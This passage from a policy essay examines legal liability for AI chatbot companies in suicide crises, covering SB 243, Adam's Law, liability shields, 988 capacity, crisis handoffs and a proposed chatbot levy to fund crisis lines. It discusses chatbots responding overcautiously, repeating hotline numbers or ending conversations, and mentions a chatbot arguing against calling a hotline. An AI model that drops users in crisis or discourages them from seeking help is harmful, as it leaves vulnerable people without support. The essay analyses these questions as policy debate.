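Supporters of legal duties on developers argue that the companies choose how the chatbot behaves, can change it overnight and earn money from its use. A family usually can't see the conversations until after the harm is done. The Raines, who backed Adam's Law, say in the Senate's announcement that companies released powerful products to children with "vastly inadequate protections". Legal duties would also stop companies from gaining an advantage by spending less on safety.

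Miers and Yeh expect the opposite effect. In their view, the new laws assume that companies must prevent suicide. Since companies will inevitably fail to prevent some, they will face a lawsuit after any conversation that somebody can link to a death. Their safest course would then be to push 988 whenever a user seems unhappy, or to end the conversation. They would also have less reason to improve how well their chatbots detect suicide risk, because better detection would give people more grounds to blame them. Miers and Yeh therefore want lawmakers to consider shields like Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most suits over what their users post. They also want governments to fund better tools, and cite a proposal in Pennsylvania to develop AI that identifies suicide risk among veterans.

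Their description doesn't fit SB 243 very well, because people can sue under that law only over injuries that result from a violation. An operator that has a proper protocol and follows it isn't liable under the statute for every death. The worry is more justified for ordinary negligence suits, in which a jury decides after a death whether the company did enough. SB 243 and Adam's Law both allow such suits, so a company can follow every rule and still lose in court.

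Parts of Adam's Law could also make companies too cautious. The law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to "treat" a child's mental health or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Helping a 15-year-old write a safety plan is one of the better-supported things a chatbot could do, but a company lawyer might well call it treatment. Showing a phone number is legally safer, even if the child has already said she won't call.

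The evidence on how companies react to liability is mixed. Google's policy for Gemini was to show crisis resources and stop, which is the blunt response that Miers and Yeh predict. OpenAI faces the most prominent suits. After the Raines sued, it added parental alerts, a helpline button and Trusted Contact, and ChatGPT kept talking to users in crisis. Journalists and legislators were also pressing OpenAI, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause of these changes. Still, its response makes it hard to claim that liability produces only hotline messages.

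Police history gives reason to doubt that a liability shield would help. Barsky and colleagues argue that courts have long protected officers from liability when an encounter with someone in crisis turns violent, and that this protection did not lead departments to invest in better responses on their own. The Memphis police, for example, started Crisis Intervention Teams after public outrage over officers' fatal shooting of a man in a mental health crisis in 1987.

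A compromise would be to give a company a defence if it follows an approved protocol. Utah's law on mental health chatbots does something similar, giving a company that files a safety policy and keeps to it a defence against certain claims. If the protocol only required showing a hotline number, the defence would protect a company whose chatbot repeated the number 100 times to the same teenager. A better protocol would have the chatbot ask about danger, offer a direct connection, and try something else when the user refuses, as Oregon's law begins to require. The defence shouldn't cover a company whose chatbot argued against calling a hotline, because the company's own product causes that harm. Partnership on AI warns that legal mandates may contradict each other or lack evidence, so any protocol would also need regular revision.

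### A duty to hand over needs somebody to receive

A company can obey any of these laws and its users may still wait for help. In the worst month, people who texted 988 waited more than 12 minutes on average for a reply. Companies that refer users to 988 don't control that wait, and no chatbot law can fix it. *DeShaney* implies that the Constitution does not give people a general right to a crisis service.

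Police experience suggests that a responder who is held responsible but has no adequate service to call on either keeps the work or drops it without a proper replacement. New York's officers still take many calls that civilian teams are too busy to answer, and English forces have refused calls that no other service had the capacity to take. Both happened because cities and governments assigned the responsibility before they built the service.

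A chatbot company in the same position might give everyone the number and treat its duty as done. Or it might keep people in its own product, for example by employing the network of licensed professionals that OpenAI said it was exploring. The company would pay for the network, which could help many people, but it would also decide who qualified and could close the network in a bad year. A public service such as 988 is open to people who use a rival chatbot or no chatbot at all.

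A legal duty alone doesn't create capacity. A 1986 law bars emergency departments from turning away patients who can't pay, but it provided no money to cover the cost, and the departments are still crowded.

### Sharing the duty between services

Even with enough counsellors, somebody has to be responsible during the handoff. The 988 and 911 systems have struggled with the same problem. Athena Forum's *SAMHSA releases publication "988 & 911"* announces guidance on it from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees 988. According to the announcement, many communities have moved mental health calls away from police, but worries about legal risk and coordination have slowed the change in others. The guidance tries to clarify each service's responsibilities. Without that clarity, a service may keep a call because passing it on feels legally riskier, or pass it on to avoid blame.

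SAMHSA wrote the guidance for states, counties, tribal nations and local communities, so for chatbot companies it is more a model than a set of rules. Under a similar agreement, the company would be responsible for noticing the danger, asking about it, offering the transfer and staying in the conversation until a counsellor answered. The crisis centre would be responsible from then on, including when the user stopped replying. Anthony Zoroya's widow alleges that the Lifeline failed him at that point.

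Crisis centres might accept this reluctantly, since it could expose them to more lawsuits over people they had never spoken to before. They would have a good case for asking the companies to record each transfer and share the cost. A timestamped record would show which party had responsibility when something went wrong.

### Who pays

States can already raise money for crisis lines from the companies whose customers use them. The National Suicide Hotline Designation Act of 2020 lets states charge a monthly fee on phone lines, like the older fees that fund 911, and roughly a dozen had introduced one by 2025. California started at 8 cents a line per month, and Washington charges 40 cents. States may spend the money only on 988 and related crisis services. The federal law covers phone lines and internet calling, so a fee on chatbots would need new legislation.

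A chatbot levy could raise a useful sum. If a fifth of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are in the United States, a fee at California's starting rate would bring in:

180 million users × $0.08 × 12 months = about $173 million a year

At Washington's rate it would bring in $864 million, more than the roughly $520 million a year that the federal government has been spending on 988. That spending works out at about $65 for each of the Lifeline's 8 million yearly contacts, ignoring what states add. The 24,000 extra contacts a week in the earlier example would then cost:

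24,000 × 52 weeks × $65 = about $81 million a year

So even the lower fee would cover them about twice over. These figures are rough because new contacts might cost more than existing ones, especially if centres have to raise pay to attract counsellors.

Companies should pay a fee based on how many users they have. Charging them for each person their chatbots refer would be simpler, but it would give them a financial reason to refer fewer people. A fee based on users stays the same however many people the chatbot refers. Companies whose chatbots never refer anyone would also pay it, whereas they would pay nothing under a charge per referral.

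The strongest objection to a levy is that it would make chatbot companies pay for a need they mostly did not create. Many of the people they refer were suicidal before they opened the chat, and some would have called 988 anyway. Phone companies did not cause their customers' crises either, but states charge them because people use phones to reach help and because a small fee spread over many customers is easy to collect.

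Money raised by a levy can be diverted. The Federal Communications Commission has reported for years that some states spend 911 phone fees on other things. A dedicated fund with public accounts would reduce that risk, and it might also protect specialist services such as the line for young LGBTQ+ people, which the government closed in 2025. Most chatbot users pay nothing, so companies couldn't add the levy to everyone's bill. They might charge paying customers more or show more advertising instead. Small developers would need an exemption, but a generous one would excuse most companion apps from contributing.

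Legislators would also have to decide when the duty starts. Collecting the levy for a year or two before requiring live transfers would give crisis centres time to hire and train counsellors. In the meantime, the law could still require companies to ask about danger, offer a local helpline and keep the conversation open, since none of those steps depends on a counsellor being available.
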